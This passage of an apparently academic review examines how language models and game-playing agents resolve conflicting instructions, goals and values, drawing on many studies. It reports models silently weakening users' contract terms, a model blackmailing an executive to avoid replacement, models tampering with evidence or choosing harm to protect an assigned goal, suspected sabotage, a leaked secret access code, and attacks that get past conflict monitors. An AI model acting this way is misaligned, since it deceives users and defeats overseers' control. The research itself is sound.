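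Nearly perpendicular directions are weak evidence of separate processes. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used three methods to find probe directions for the same conflicts in the same model, and these directions were also far apart. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.02 and 0.30. Zeng's result is a little stronger than this suggests, because a single method found that the social directions were similar to each other and the system-user direction was different. The failure of probes to transfer between categories is stronger evidence, because transfer tests whether a direction works, not just where it points.

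Zeng also used logit attribution to measure how the words of each instruction affected the first token of the reply. The two instructions pushed in opposite directions in 25.6% of system-user conflicts and 16.4% of majority-minority conflicts. In these cases, the system's instruction won only 10.9% of the time, while the majority's won 71.7% of the time. (Zeng describes the last two figures as shares of all prompts, but 71.7% can't be a share of all prompts if the instructions pushed in opposite directions in only 16.4% of them.) This supports P2 for about a quarter of the system-user conflicts and leaves it open for the rest. The first token often can't show whether the instructions conflict, because a ten-sentence answer and a four-sentence answer may well begin with the same word.

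Llama-3.1-8B thus followed social authority much more readily than the system prompt. Zeng tried to transfer that deference to system prompts by steering along the difference between the model's average activations for majority conflicts and for system-user conflicts. The test question was "What is the capital of China?", with either the system prompt or the user asking for fewer than 5 words and the other asking for more than 30. Stronger steering shortened the answer in both arrangements. Zeng concluded that the vector amplifies instruction-following regardless of role, but it may simply shorten answers. A random vector also shortened them in one of the two arrangements.

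The models tested therefore seem unlikely to have a single arbiter for all instruction conflicts, and there is even less reason to expect one that also decides between refusing and complying. The best evidence for a single arbiter is the average of the four probe directions, but the researchers tested it on the same four pairs they used to build it. Averaging three of the directions and using the result to steer the fourth conflict would show whether the directions really share a component.

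### Where reasoning models fail

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, there is more evidence of how it mishandled a conflict. Kariyappa and Suh sorted violations by the first step that failed. The model might omit or misstate the system's instruction in its reasoning, mention both instructions but rank them wrongly, or rank them correctly but still break the rule in its reply. They made the task harder by inserting up to eight harmless exchanges between the system prompt and the conflicting request.

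The typical failure differed between models and tasks. On formatting rules, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly ranked the system and user instructions wrongly when they were close together, and increasingly overlooked the system instruction as the conversation grew. On safety rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly reasoned correctly and then broke the rule. Kariyappa and Suh illustrate this failure with an example in which the system prompt forbade revealing the access code "noragrets" and the user asked for pseudocode describing the system prompt. The reasoning included the requirement that the reply not contain the code, but the pseudocode in the reply contained it.

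Only a wrong ranking of the instructions looks much like one tendency losing to another. When the system's instruction is missing from the reasoning, it may not have been active, in which case P2 is false. It could also have been active without appearing in the text, so Kariyappa and Suh treat the reasoning as evidence of what the model computed, not as a complete record. The leaked access code suggests a different problem, since the model had apparently decided which instruction took priority but did not detect that its pseudocode would violate that ranking.

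A simpler experiment shows that a model can recognize a conflict between instructions when asked about it, yet still follow the lower-ranking one. The system prompt told Gemma-4-31B to respond only in English, and the last message asked it to rewrite its previous answer in French. With one exchange between the two instructions, the model kept to English 61.7% of the time, and with eight it never did. When asked whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, however, it answered correctly almost every time, regardless of the conversation's length. That question directs the model to look for a conflict, so the English-only rule may still have been nearly inactive while the model was writing French.

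Kariyappa and Suh use this ability in two monitors, which don't change the model's weights, unlike methods that fine-tune a model to respect the hierarchy. One runs a second copy of the model alongside the first to check the latest message for conflicts, and restarts the reply with a warning if it finds one. The other has the model check its finished draft and rewrite it if necessary. Checking the draft reduced violations of formatting rules by 81% to 99% in three models, but increased median response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the parallel check.

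The monitors were less effective against an attacker who kept revising the prompt. In GPT-5.3, the parallel check reduced successful attacks by 45% and the draft check reduced them by 30%. The parallel check had detected the conflict in nearly all the attacks that still succeeded, so the model broke the rule even after a warning that named the conflict. When a warning works, it probably does so by restating the system's instruction close to the reply, which strengthens the tendency to follow it, and none of these results requires a change in weighting.

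### An instruction against a pattern

Earlier turns in a conversation can also work against an instruction, even if no one gives a contrary instruction. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, told models to answer every question with a fixed phrase, such as "USA". They then inserted 1 to 50 prewritten exchanges in which the assistant answered "EU" instead, and asked a new question. The tendency to continue the pattern in the text favors "EU", which conflicts with the instruction.

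Averaged over all lengths and phrases, the rate at which models followed the instruction ranged from 1% to 99% across the 13 models. Four fell to 50% or below after a single contrary exchange. Scores on standard tests of ability did not predict which models would keep following the instruction. Llama 3.3 70B was by far the most resistant.

Llama 3.3 resists the pattern, but it also follows an instruction less often when the instruction comes from the system prompt. A strong tendency to obey users would explain both results, because Camassa and Shiller put their instruction in the user's message. This explanation depends only on the strength of that tendency and needs no arbiter, and a general arbiter that favored authoritative instructions would be unlikely to produce both results.

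Models resisted the pattern better when they had to write full replies, for example in Russian after a series of replies in French. Camassa and Shiller tested on three models whether this was because full replies require engagement with the question or because they are more varied. Classifying each question as science or humanities requires attention to the question but produces one-word answers, and the models resisted the pattern no better than with fixed phrases. Writing a few sentences of facts on an unrelated topic requires no attention to the question, yet the models resisted much better. The variety of the earlier answers therefore seems to matter more than engagement, presumably because identical answers are easier to copy. This again suggests that the outcome depends on the strength of the competing tendency, in this case copying.

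The content of the instruction also mattered, especially for Claude Opus 4.6. It followed instructions to repeat a phrase 87% of the time when the phrase was true or fitted its training, such as "I love being helpful", but only 6% of the time when the phrase was false or went against its training, such as "I hate being helpful". However, the pattern always showed the opposite phrase, so the two cases differ in the pull of the pattern as well as the pull of the instruction. The experiment also always included at least one contrary exchange, so it did not measure how readily Claude writes "I hate being helpful" when nothing opposes the instruction.

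Written reasoning raised the rate at which Hermes-4 70B followed the fixed-phrase instructions from 2% to 68%. In some cases, though, the model correctly worked out what it should write and then wrote the pattern anyway, a failure similar to the leak of the access code.

*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) suggests that later context in such experiments may change how a model interprets an instruction, rather than whether it complies. After fifty answers of "EU" and no complaint from the user, a model could reasonably conclude that the instruction had lapsed. It would then have no active tendency to write "USA", and P2 would be false. A reminder of the instruction just before the last question would help distinguish the two explanations, though it would also strengthen the instruction.

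### Silent overrides

A model may also depart from a clear instruction even when nothing in the conversation conflicts with it. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business tasks, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or writing an HR policy, and counted how often each model weakened or changed what the user had asked for without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 62 tasks (42.8%) and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 (29.7%). The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, and the highest of them, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, reached 13.8%. The two Claude models overrode instructions most often in legal work, at 70.8%, compared with 19.9% for the rest.

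AlShikh is the chief technology officer and a co-founder of WRITER, which sells its own language models to businesses and competes with the firms whose models the study ranks. The gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but an independent replication would be valuable because deciding whether a contract clause has become weaker takes more judgment than checking for valid JSON.

An override of this kind could occur because a trained tendency towards caution outweighed an active tendency to follow the instruction. The model may also have reasoned that the user would be better off with different terms. Or it may have written the usual clause out of habit, without detecting that the user wanted something else.

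When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude overrides, the model said in 75.4% of cases that it had substituted its own judgment. That may not be a reliable explanation. Breunig (2026) warns in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model will almost always apologize to an annoyed user, even for a good decision. Camassa and Shiller's results give another reason for doubt. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the instruction in 13.8% of cases, immediately before following it in 93.1%. A model that predicts its own next answer this badly may be no better at explaining its past answers.

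Breunig favors habit as the explanation. Developers train models to get on with a task without constantly asking questions, so the models fill gaps with whatever is most typical of their training. In Breunig's experiments, Claude kept changing several variables at once, and written guidance to change one thing at a time largely fixed the problem. *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (2026) describes a similar case. Lundqvist asked Claude Opus 5.5 for documents that would make it believable for an AI to accept correction even in extreme cases, and Claude added a clause that let a model decline changes it found abhorrent. Lundqvist took this as a sign that Claude does worse on tasks it dislikes. When pressed, Claude found no recorded reason for the clause and guessed that it had copied a common phrase, but that guess is no better evidence of the cause than an apology would be.

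Some users have accused Claude of deliberate sabotage. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team denied that the company had trained it to do this, according to the Chinese news report *Claude正暗中搞砸用户的工作？* (观察者网, 2026). The report also describes a test in which researchers told Claude that its code would help train another AI model and that no human would review the code. Claude's success rate at first appeared to fall by 25%, but in a larger follow-up the quality of its work fell by 7%, too little to rule out chance.

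The examples in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) look more like judgment. In one, a model asked to summarize a document reasoned at length that the document was fabricated propaganda, then wrote a summary that did not reflect its contents. In others, GPT-4o reversed a document's claims without saying so, despite a system prompt instruction meant to prevent this. The paper attributes these failures to a priority learned in alignment training that overrides the instruction as the model writes. If so, the instruction lost out to a stronger tendency, but the same replies could come from a model that had decided not to spread a falsehood.

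Experiments could separate these explanations better than questioning the model. Suppose a user asks for a contract with a 90-day payment term and the model writes 30 days. If the model writes 30 days just as often when the user doesn't mention a term, the instruction had no effect. If the instruction makes 30 days less common but doesn't eliminate it, the instruction had some effect but was sometimes overridden. The experimenter could then add to the prompt that the company's lawyers have already approved the longer term. A model that had judged the term too risky should now write 90 days, whereas a habit of writing 30 would probably persist.

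## Goal misgeneralization: two goals or one wrong goal

The tidying robot that still carries rubbish to the door after someone moves the bin may have learned only to go to the door. Or it may have learned both to go to the door and to go to the bin, and followed the first tendency when the two conflicted. Arbitration can explain the mistake only in the second case. Researchers have studied the difference mostly in small agents that play simple video games, because they can control everything these agents see in training.

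### Two accounts of the same mistake

The standard account of goal misgeneralization is that the agent learned one wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game where a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. They concluded that it had learned to move right, which had earned the same reward in training and was apparently easier to learn.

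Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe the cause more generally. Two settings of a network's weights can do equally well in training and behave differently elsewhere. Which one training finds depends on chance and on inductive bias, the tendency of a given kind of network to learn some patterns more readily than others. Their definition requires only that the agent's behaviour fit an unintended goal, not that the network represent any goal internally. It therefore doesn't rule out that the network also learned a second goal that didn't control its behaviour.

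According to the contest account, the agent learned both goals because both led to reward, and which one it pursues depends on the situation. An agent whose only goal is to reach the corner of a maze should go there wherever the cheese is, and find the cheese only by accident. An agent with both goals should sometimes go to the cheese instead, and researchers should be able to predict when from features of the maze. They should also be able to change its network in ways that weaken either goal without weakening the other.

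Mixed behaviour alone is weak evidence that two goals are competing. An agent with the single goal "go to the cheese if it is near, otherwise to the corner" would make the same choices, so internal features that can be manipulated to change the agent's behaviour matter more as evidence.

Agents trained on the game CoinRun show little sign of a second goal. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their agent missed it somewhat less often, which might suggest that it was also seeking the coin. But in a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, and suggested that the first agent was just better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

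Behaviour was more mixed in a game that Shah and colleagues built, in which agents collect apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. One agent was trained only on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, but it also collected some apples. The researchers place its goal in the middle of a spectrum between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are present.

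### The cheese and the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports the founding experiment for the contest account. Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, supervised the work. The experiment used a network with 3.5 million weights that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

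Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time, making over a third fewer errors. The distances were the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps between those last two. The network was less likely to choose the cheese as each distance increased.

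The straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese is the most interesting of the three, because only the number of steps should matter for an agent trying to reach the cheese quickly. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal. The evidence for this is thin, since leaving that distance out lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%, and the distance had no effect in several of the other networks they checked. The choice does depend on context, but these distances could just determine how strongly the cheese attracts the network, in which case the stronger tendency would win without an arbiter.

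Two related networks were trained with the cheese in the corner square or in the 2 × 2 squares around it. They did not pursue cheese outside the top-right region at all, so a single wrong goal describes them well. The two-goal and one-goal accounts may therefore each be right about different networks from the same training procedure.

The researchers looked for the cheese goal in a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In eleven channels, the high activations appeared to follow the cheese. The researchers then replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The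 channels therefore carry mainly the position of the cheese, along with some other information about the maze.

When Mini and colleagues set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. The agent was harder to steer to places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better than editing one, and putting real cheese at the target worked better still, so other parts of the network must track cheese too. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises this possibility as a general difficulty for this kind of research, since one system may contain several algorithms that all lead to the cheese.

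The evidence for the corner goal is much weaker. Mini and colleagues inferred it from behaviour and located no channels for it. They built a steering vector by subtracting the activations in an ordinary maze from those in a copy with a path to the extreme top right. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. They also built a cheese vector by subtracting the activations in a maze without cheese from those in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent ignore the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

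This supports only half of P1. The agent still heads for the top right when there is no cheese, so that tendency can work alone. Nobody has shown the reverse by stopping the agent from going to the corner while leaving it able to find cheese, so heading for the top right might be the network's default behavior when nothing attracts the agent, rather than a rival goal.

The experiment doesn't support P3 either. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, and editing a channel resembles putting cheese somewhere else. Both interventions change the network's information about the cheese, and therefore the strength of its cheese-seeking tendency, but not how it weighs that tendency against the tendency to go to the corner.

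### What training does to each goal

If an agent can have both goals, its training should determine how strong each one is. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of training levels that tell the two goals apart. In one of their games, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. Reaching the cheese (the right goal) and reaching the corner are rewarded equally when the cheese is in the corner, but only reaching the cheese is rewarded when it is elsewhere.

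Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so rare levels have little influence. Suppose the highest possible reward is 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can produce this mouse. The researchers prove more generally that if the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the shortfall in average reward that training tolerates, at least one acceptable policy pursues the wrong goal.

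Their remedy uses regret, the difference between the best reward possible in a level and the reward the agent gets. Minimax regret training aims to minimize regret when an adversary chooses the levels. Against a mouse that always goes to the corner, the adversary would choose mazes with the cheese far from the corner, where the regret is close to 1. The researchers prove that a policy within a given tolerance of the minimax optimum also comes within that tolerance of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever mixture of levels it meets.

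Practical methods only approximate this, by storing levels on which the agent seems to have high regret and training on them more often. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal until levels that distinguished the goals made up about 10% of training levels in two of the three games, and about 1% in the third. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. In the cheese game, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The best one, which used the exact maximum reward for each level, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. When the same method used estimated maximums, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated game.

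A single distinguishing maze is enough to identify the right goal, so the share of such mazes must matter because it sets how strongly training favours the cheese. The researchers also tested mice in one maze with the cheese in 122 different positions, and the mice succeeded in more of them as the share rose. This looks more like a tendency growing stronger and prevailing in more positions than like a switch from one goal to the other. But a single goal with a condition, such as "go to the cheese if it is within ten squares", could produce the same pattern if the distance grew during training.

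*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) follows an agent through training in a simpler world, where the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left at random. Then it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese when it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese. When the cheese was on the way, the middle-stage policy served both the goal of reaching the top-left region and the goal of reaching the cheese, so an observer who saw only those mazes couldn't tell which goal the agent was pursuing.

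An agent that trains on one goal and then another has reason to learn both. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, and in most cases then trained them on a second object. They then tested the agents in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs. A single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs. The preferences agents learned in the first stage also persisted through the second.

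To explain this, Brown and Young treat an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the total reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4, all features are equally easy to learn, and everything starts at 0. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. If the second object is a black cross, its shape already gives it a value of 2, so training adds 1 to "cross" and 1 to "black". The agent then prefers a red ring (value 2) to a black ring (value 1), although it trained on black more recently. This model predicted the agents' choices better than one based only on the last stage of training, but a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well.

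Results like these make it harder to say whether an agent has one goal or two. An agent that values red at 2 and black at 1 would make the same choices whether it had two competing goals or a single goal that mixes both. The two descriptions differ only if the network stores the values separately, so that damage to one spares the other (P1). A single score per object also predicts the choices well, so there is little need for an arbiter to explain them. But Brown and Young fitted the scores to choices between objects, so the scores would include any extra weight that an object gets when it competes with another.

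### Harm in defence of an assigned goal

A language model can face a similar choice when its instructions give it a goal. In one well-known safety test, a model blackmails an executive to avoid being replaced. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) treats such cases as conflicts in which the model must either do something harmful or lose its goal. The goal comes from the prompt rather than from a coincidence in training, so these cases aren't strictly goal misgeneralization, but researchers can use them to test whether two separately measured strengths predict the outcome.

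The experiment tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 252 conflicts, each pairing one of 14 goals with one of 18 harms. The goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths, and the harms ranged from leaking a meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. The model had to answer with a single letter. The margin was its score for the harmful option minus its score for refusing, averaged over ten versions of each prompt.

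In separate questions, the researchers asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harms would be worse to commit. They turned the answers into one scale of importance for goals and one of severity for harms. No question used to build the scales set a goal against a harm. They then tested how well the scales predicted the margins of conflicts that they had left out when fitting the formula:

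| What the formula uses | Variation explained in held-out conflicts |
|---|---|
| Goal importance only | 23.4% |
| Harm severity only | 30.2% |
| Both, added together | 55.8% |
| Both, plus an interaction between them | 59.2% |
| A separate effect for each goal and harm, added together | 81.0% |
| The same, plus an interaction | 88.8% |

The effects of the goal and the harm are therefore largely additive. A more important goal moves the model towards harm by about the same amount whatever the harm, and the formula did almost as well on goals whose conflicts were not used to fit it (54.4%). An ideal gate would have produced a large interaction, because the severity of the harm would stop mattering once the gate had selected the goal. The goal and the harm evidently both affect the margin, as P2 requires, although Jaipersaud and Creager looked only at the model's outputs.

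The results don't settle P3. A model can judge that a loss would be bad without working to prevent it, so the scales are not quite solo baselines. Solo baselines would measure how reliably the model pursues each goal when no harm is necessary, and how firmly it refuses each harm when no goal is at stake. The rise from 55.8% to 81.0% also shows that the scales leave out a good deal about particular goals and harms. This could be unmeasured strength, or extra weight that some goals get in a conflict.

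Presentation changed the outcome considerably. When the researchers embedded 94 of the conflicts in short fictional scenarios, the margins moved towards refusal according to the line

new margin = −7.53 + 1.10 × old margin

The scenario seems to have added a roughly constant push towards refusal, though it also changed the order of the conflicts somewhat. If it had instead reduced the weight of both the goal and the harm, the slope would have fallen well below 1.

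Jaipersaud and Creager then let the model act as an agent with a simulated mailbox. It took the harmful action in 45.3% of runs when the prompt spelled out the conflict, but in only 2.8% when it had to find the relevant emails and work out the conflict itself. The lower figure is weak evidence of harm avoidance, because in 84% of those runs the model neither took the harmful action nor refused, and in many of them it may never have discovered that its goal was under threat. In the remaining runs, it took the harmful action about one time in six.

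## Trade-offs between values

Many conflicts between values have no clearly wrong answer, unlike a model's choice to cancel an emergency dispatch to protect its goal. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an internet company that serves both wealthy cities and poor rural communities. The company asks whether it should charge the poorer customers less, and a sensible adviser could say yes or no. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

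A single answer of this kind can't show that arbitration failed. Researchers can test whether a model weighs values consistently by comparing its answers, but they need a written standard to test whether it weighs them as its developers intended.

### What specifications leave open

A model specification such as OpenAI's is the obvious standard for judging how a model trades one value off against another. Zhang and colleagues started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and generated over 300,000 user queries that each set two values against each other. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the queries, and other models, mostly Claude, scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). At least two models differed meaningfully in more than 220,000 scenarios. In more than 70,000, some models favoured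 a value that others opposed.

Models from different companies may differ because their developers want different things, so the researchers also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. All five broke it 5 to 13 times as often in the scenarios that divided the models most. Some of these scenarios may have no compliant answer. For example, a rule to assume the best intentions conflicts with a rule to prevent harm when someone asks for risky information that could also serve legitimate research. In such cases, the models seemed to take "arbitrary positions within the trade-off".

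It was also unclear what counted as compliance. Three models judged the answers and agreed only moderately (Fleiss's kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In one dispute, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted an answer that pushed back on the user's request, as a conscientious employee might. Claude Sonnet 4 objected that the user only wanted supplied material transformed, which the specification allows. Companies can rewrite specifications to guide judgment in such cases, but until they do, nobody can tell how they meant models to weigh the competing values.

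The scenario count makes the size of the disagreement look more certain than it is, because both the values and most of the judgments came from Claude models. The researchers acknowledge that pretraining data and training methods may explain some of the differences between models.

### Priorities that change with the situation

*Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's priorities as a graph. Each value or instruction is a node, and an arrow runs from one to another if the model favours the first when it can't satisfy both. The arrows depend on the context. For a novelist, creativity may come before factual accuracy, but for a researcher accuracy should come first. The paper is conceptual, with no measurements, but the graph helps define inconsistency. An arrow that reverses for a good reason, as it does between the novelist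 and the researcher, is not a fault.

Some conflicts between values may have no correct ranking. Tang and colleagues give the example of an AI that monitors a medical laboratory and discovers that another AI has falsified data about a drug. It has to choose between reporting the fraud and protecting sick children who depend on the drug. The researchers ask whether a model in that position should refuse to choose, present several ethical views, or let the user set the priorities beforehand.

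Other reversals are harder to defend. *To Whom Do Language Models Align?* (2026) tested ten models on 7,136 legal and medical scenarios in which the demands of users, institutions and professional standards conflict. For instance, a hospital administrator might want to cut costs in a way the medical evidence doesn't support. The models upheld professional standards when asked for advice, but often failed to when asked to carry out a task with the same content, such as drafting a document. Whether they put the user or the authority first also differed between medicine and law.

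Models mainly failed by omission, producing something harmful without mentioning a relevant fact they demonstrably knew. One model noted in its written reasoning that a drug had been withdrawn, then recommended it under pressure from an authority without mentioning the withdrawal, so ignorance can't explain its answer. In other cases, a request for a draft may never have activated the tendency to check the facts. If so, there was no conflict between tendencies, and P2 is false.

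The opposite can happen when a model works as an agent. *Investigating Alignment Conflicts in Tool-Calling Enabled LLMs* gave open models confidential documents that put public welfare in conflict with the models' operating instructions. Across 128 scenarios, the models overrode the instructions up to 47.7% of the time. Some reported wrongdoing to outsiders, which might be defensible, but some tampered with evidence, which neither public welfare nor the instructions seem to call for.

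A model's questionnaire answers are a poor guide to how it chooses between conflicting values. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten basic human values, then 1,440 questions that set pairs of those values against each other. Compared with the questionnaire, benevolence (care for people close to oneself) and tradition gained relative priority in all ten models. Conformity and power each lost priority in nine models, and universalism (concern for everyone) lost priority in eight. Part of this shift may come from the choice of scenarios, since the questions paired each value with only some of the others. Hedonism, for example, was paired only with conformity and tradition.

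Prompts also easily changed the priorities the models enacted. The researchers asked each model to argue as someone who favoured a value, as someone who opposed it, and from no particular position. The value's score followed the expected order in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. When the prompt demanded an immediate, binding choice, scores for security rose and scores for hedonism fell in all ten models. However, no model's answers opposed universalism or self-direction on average, even when the prompt invited criticism of them.

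### Does a model have a ranking?

Researchers often summarize such choices as a single ranking. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, for example, describes a tool that generates conflicts automatically and derives a ranking of values from the model's free-text answers. A ranking can represent the choices only if they are transitive. For instance, a model that puts privacy before honesty and honesty before helpfulness must also put privacy before helpfulness. If it puts helpfulness before privacy, the three values form a cycle and none comes first.

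The classic objection to cyclic preferences is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and holds A. They would pay a little each time to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, ending up with A again and less money. For a model that advises people, the more practical problem is that its recommendation would depend on which options it compared last.

Any system that gives each option one fixed score and picks the higher is transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Many reward models work this way. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains that the usual Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference, so it can't represent a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A real cycle in a model's choices between values would therefore rule out one fixed score for each value.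 It wouldn't show that the model has an arbiter, because sensitivity to wording could produce the same cycle.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on pairs of moral violations, such as a breach of loyalty and a breach of fairness. Each of the 60 sets of choices covered all pairs of seven moral principles. In 36 sets, the model's more probable choices fitted a single ranking. The model followed the ranking with a probability of at least 90% for every pair in only 8 sets.

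Sixty percent is far above chance. Seven principles form 21 pairs, so there are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, possible patterns of choice, and only 7! = 5,040 of them are rankings. Coin flips would produce a ranking about once in 400 sets. The choices clearly have structure, but it may have little to do with morality. When the researchers reversed the order of the two options, 26 of 30 comparisons gave a different ranking or different violations of transitivity. In one case, physical harm went from the worst kind of violation to the second least bad. If a prompt always lists the principles in the same order, a model that always picks the first option will produce a perfect ranking, and reversing the options will reverse that ranking.

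Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over severity and presentation order, which hid this variation. Four of the five models then had a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. These four rankings were nearly identical and resembled those of most people, but each differed from every ranking based on a single set of that model's choices. The models answered without reasoning first, so models that reason may be more stable.

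Cycles might also arise because a model has several rankings. Suppose it uses A > B > C a third of the time, B > C > A another third and C > A > B the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but two-thirds of the time the model picks A over B, and it picks B over C and C over A just as often. Condorcet described this paradox for voters, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applies it to seven open models.

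A single ranking with random noise did not explain the models' choices. If a model with such a ranking picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models violated this rule more than noise could explain, even when the prompt's wording and order stayed fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better than a single one. On dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of almost five.

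Chawla and colleagues suggest that models absorb the conflicting outlooks of the many people who wrote their training data, but they present the mixture as a description of behaviour, not a mechanism. This suggestion calls for caution because OLMo 3 7B also needed the equivalent of almost five rankings in their control task, which asked which of two American cities had more people. A clash of values cannot explain that result. Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of their 60 sets could have come from any mixture of rankings. Their test was stricter because it required an exact fit, and a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking without fitting them exactly.

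### Estimating the weights

Even a stable ranking of values would not show how much of one value a model gives up for another. Researchers can estimate this by varying what is at stake on each side and fitting weights to the model's choices. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did so for conflicts of interest in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. Their system prompt encouraged 23 models to favour sponsored flights but did not require it. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an otherwise similar one at about half the price. Eighteen models chose the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the newer models the paper highlights, the average rate of choosing it ranged from 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

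In a further test, they varied the user's wealth w and the airline's commission rate r, and fitted the formula

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β · (c₀ − c₁)/w + γ · r · c₁

where c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight and c₀ the price of the other. The baseline α captures a general leaning towards sponsored flights, β the weight on the user's interests, and γ the weight on the company's. Most models responded to the cost to the user, and fewer responded consistently to the commission. For Gemini 3 Pro, β was 2.57 and γ only 0.01.

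The weights have the same ceiling problem as solo baselines. Claude 4.5 Opus with extended thinking got zero for both weights, presumably because it hardly ever recommended the sponsored flight, so its choices varied too little to show what influenced them. A low β is also ambiguous because the researchers calculated the user's loss themselves. The model might give that loss little weight, or it might barely have detected it.

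Some of the variation looks reasonable. Models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of apparently wealthy users and 48.6% of apparently poorer ones, and the extra cost matters less to the wealthy. It seems less likely that OpenAI intended the behaviour of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which often recommended the sponsored flight at rates above 90% even when the system prompt told them to act only in the customer's interest. The user may have more influence than the system prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a user request of about thirty tokens removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them, but the request did not work for harmful sponsored products.

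Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, measured more of what happens on the model's side. They borrowed a formula that psychologists use to explain polite speech. Someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tastes. The speaker gives each possible reply u a total utility

U(u) = ω(inf) · U(inf) + ω(soc) · U(soc) + ω(pre) · U(pre)

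and chooses it with a probability proportional to e^(αU), where α here determines how reliably the best reply wins. The informational utility U(inf) is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the true rating. The social utility U(soc) is the rating the listener will infer on average, since a higher one is more pleasant to hear. The presentational utility U(pre) measures how well the reply conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project.

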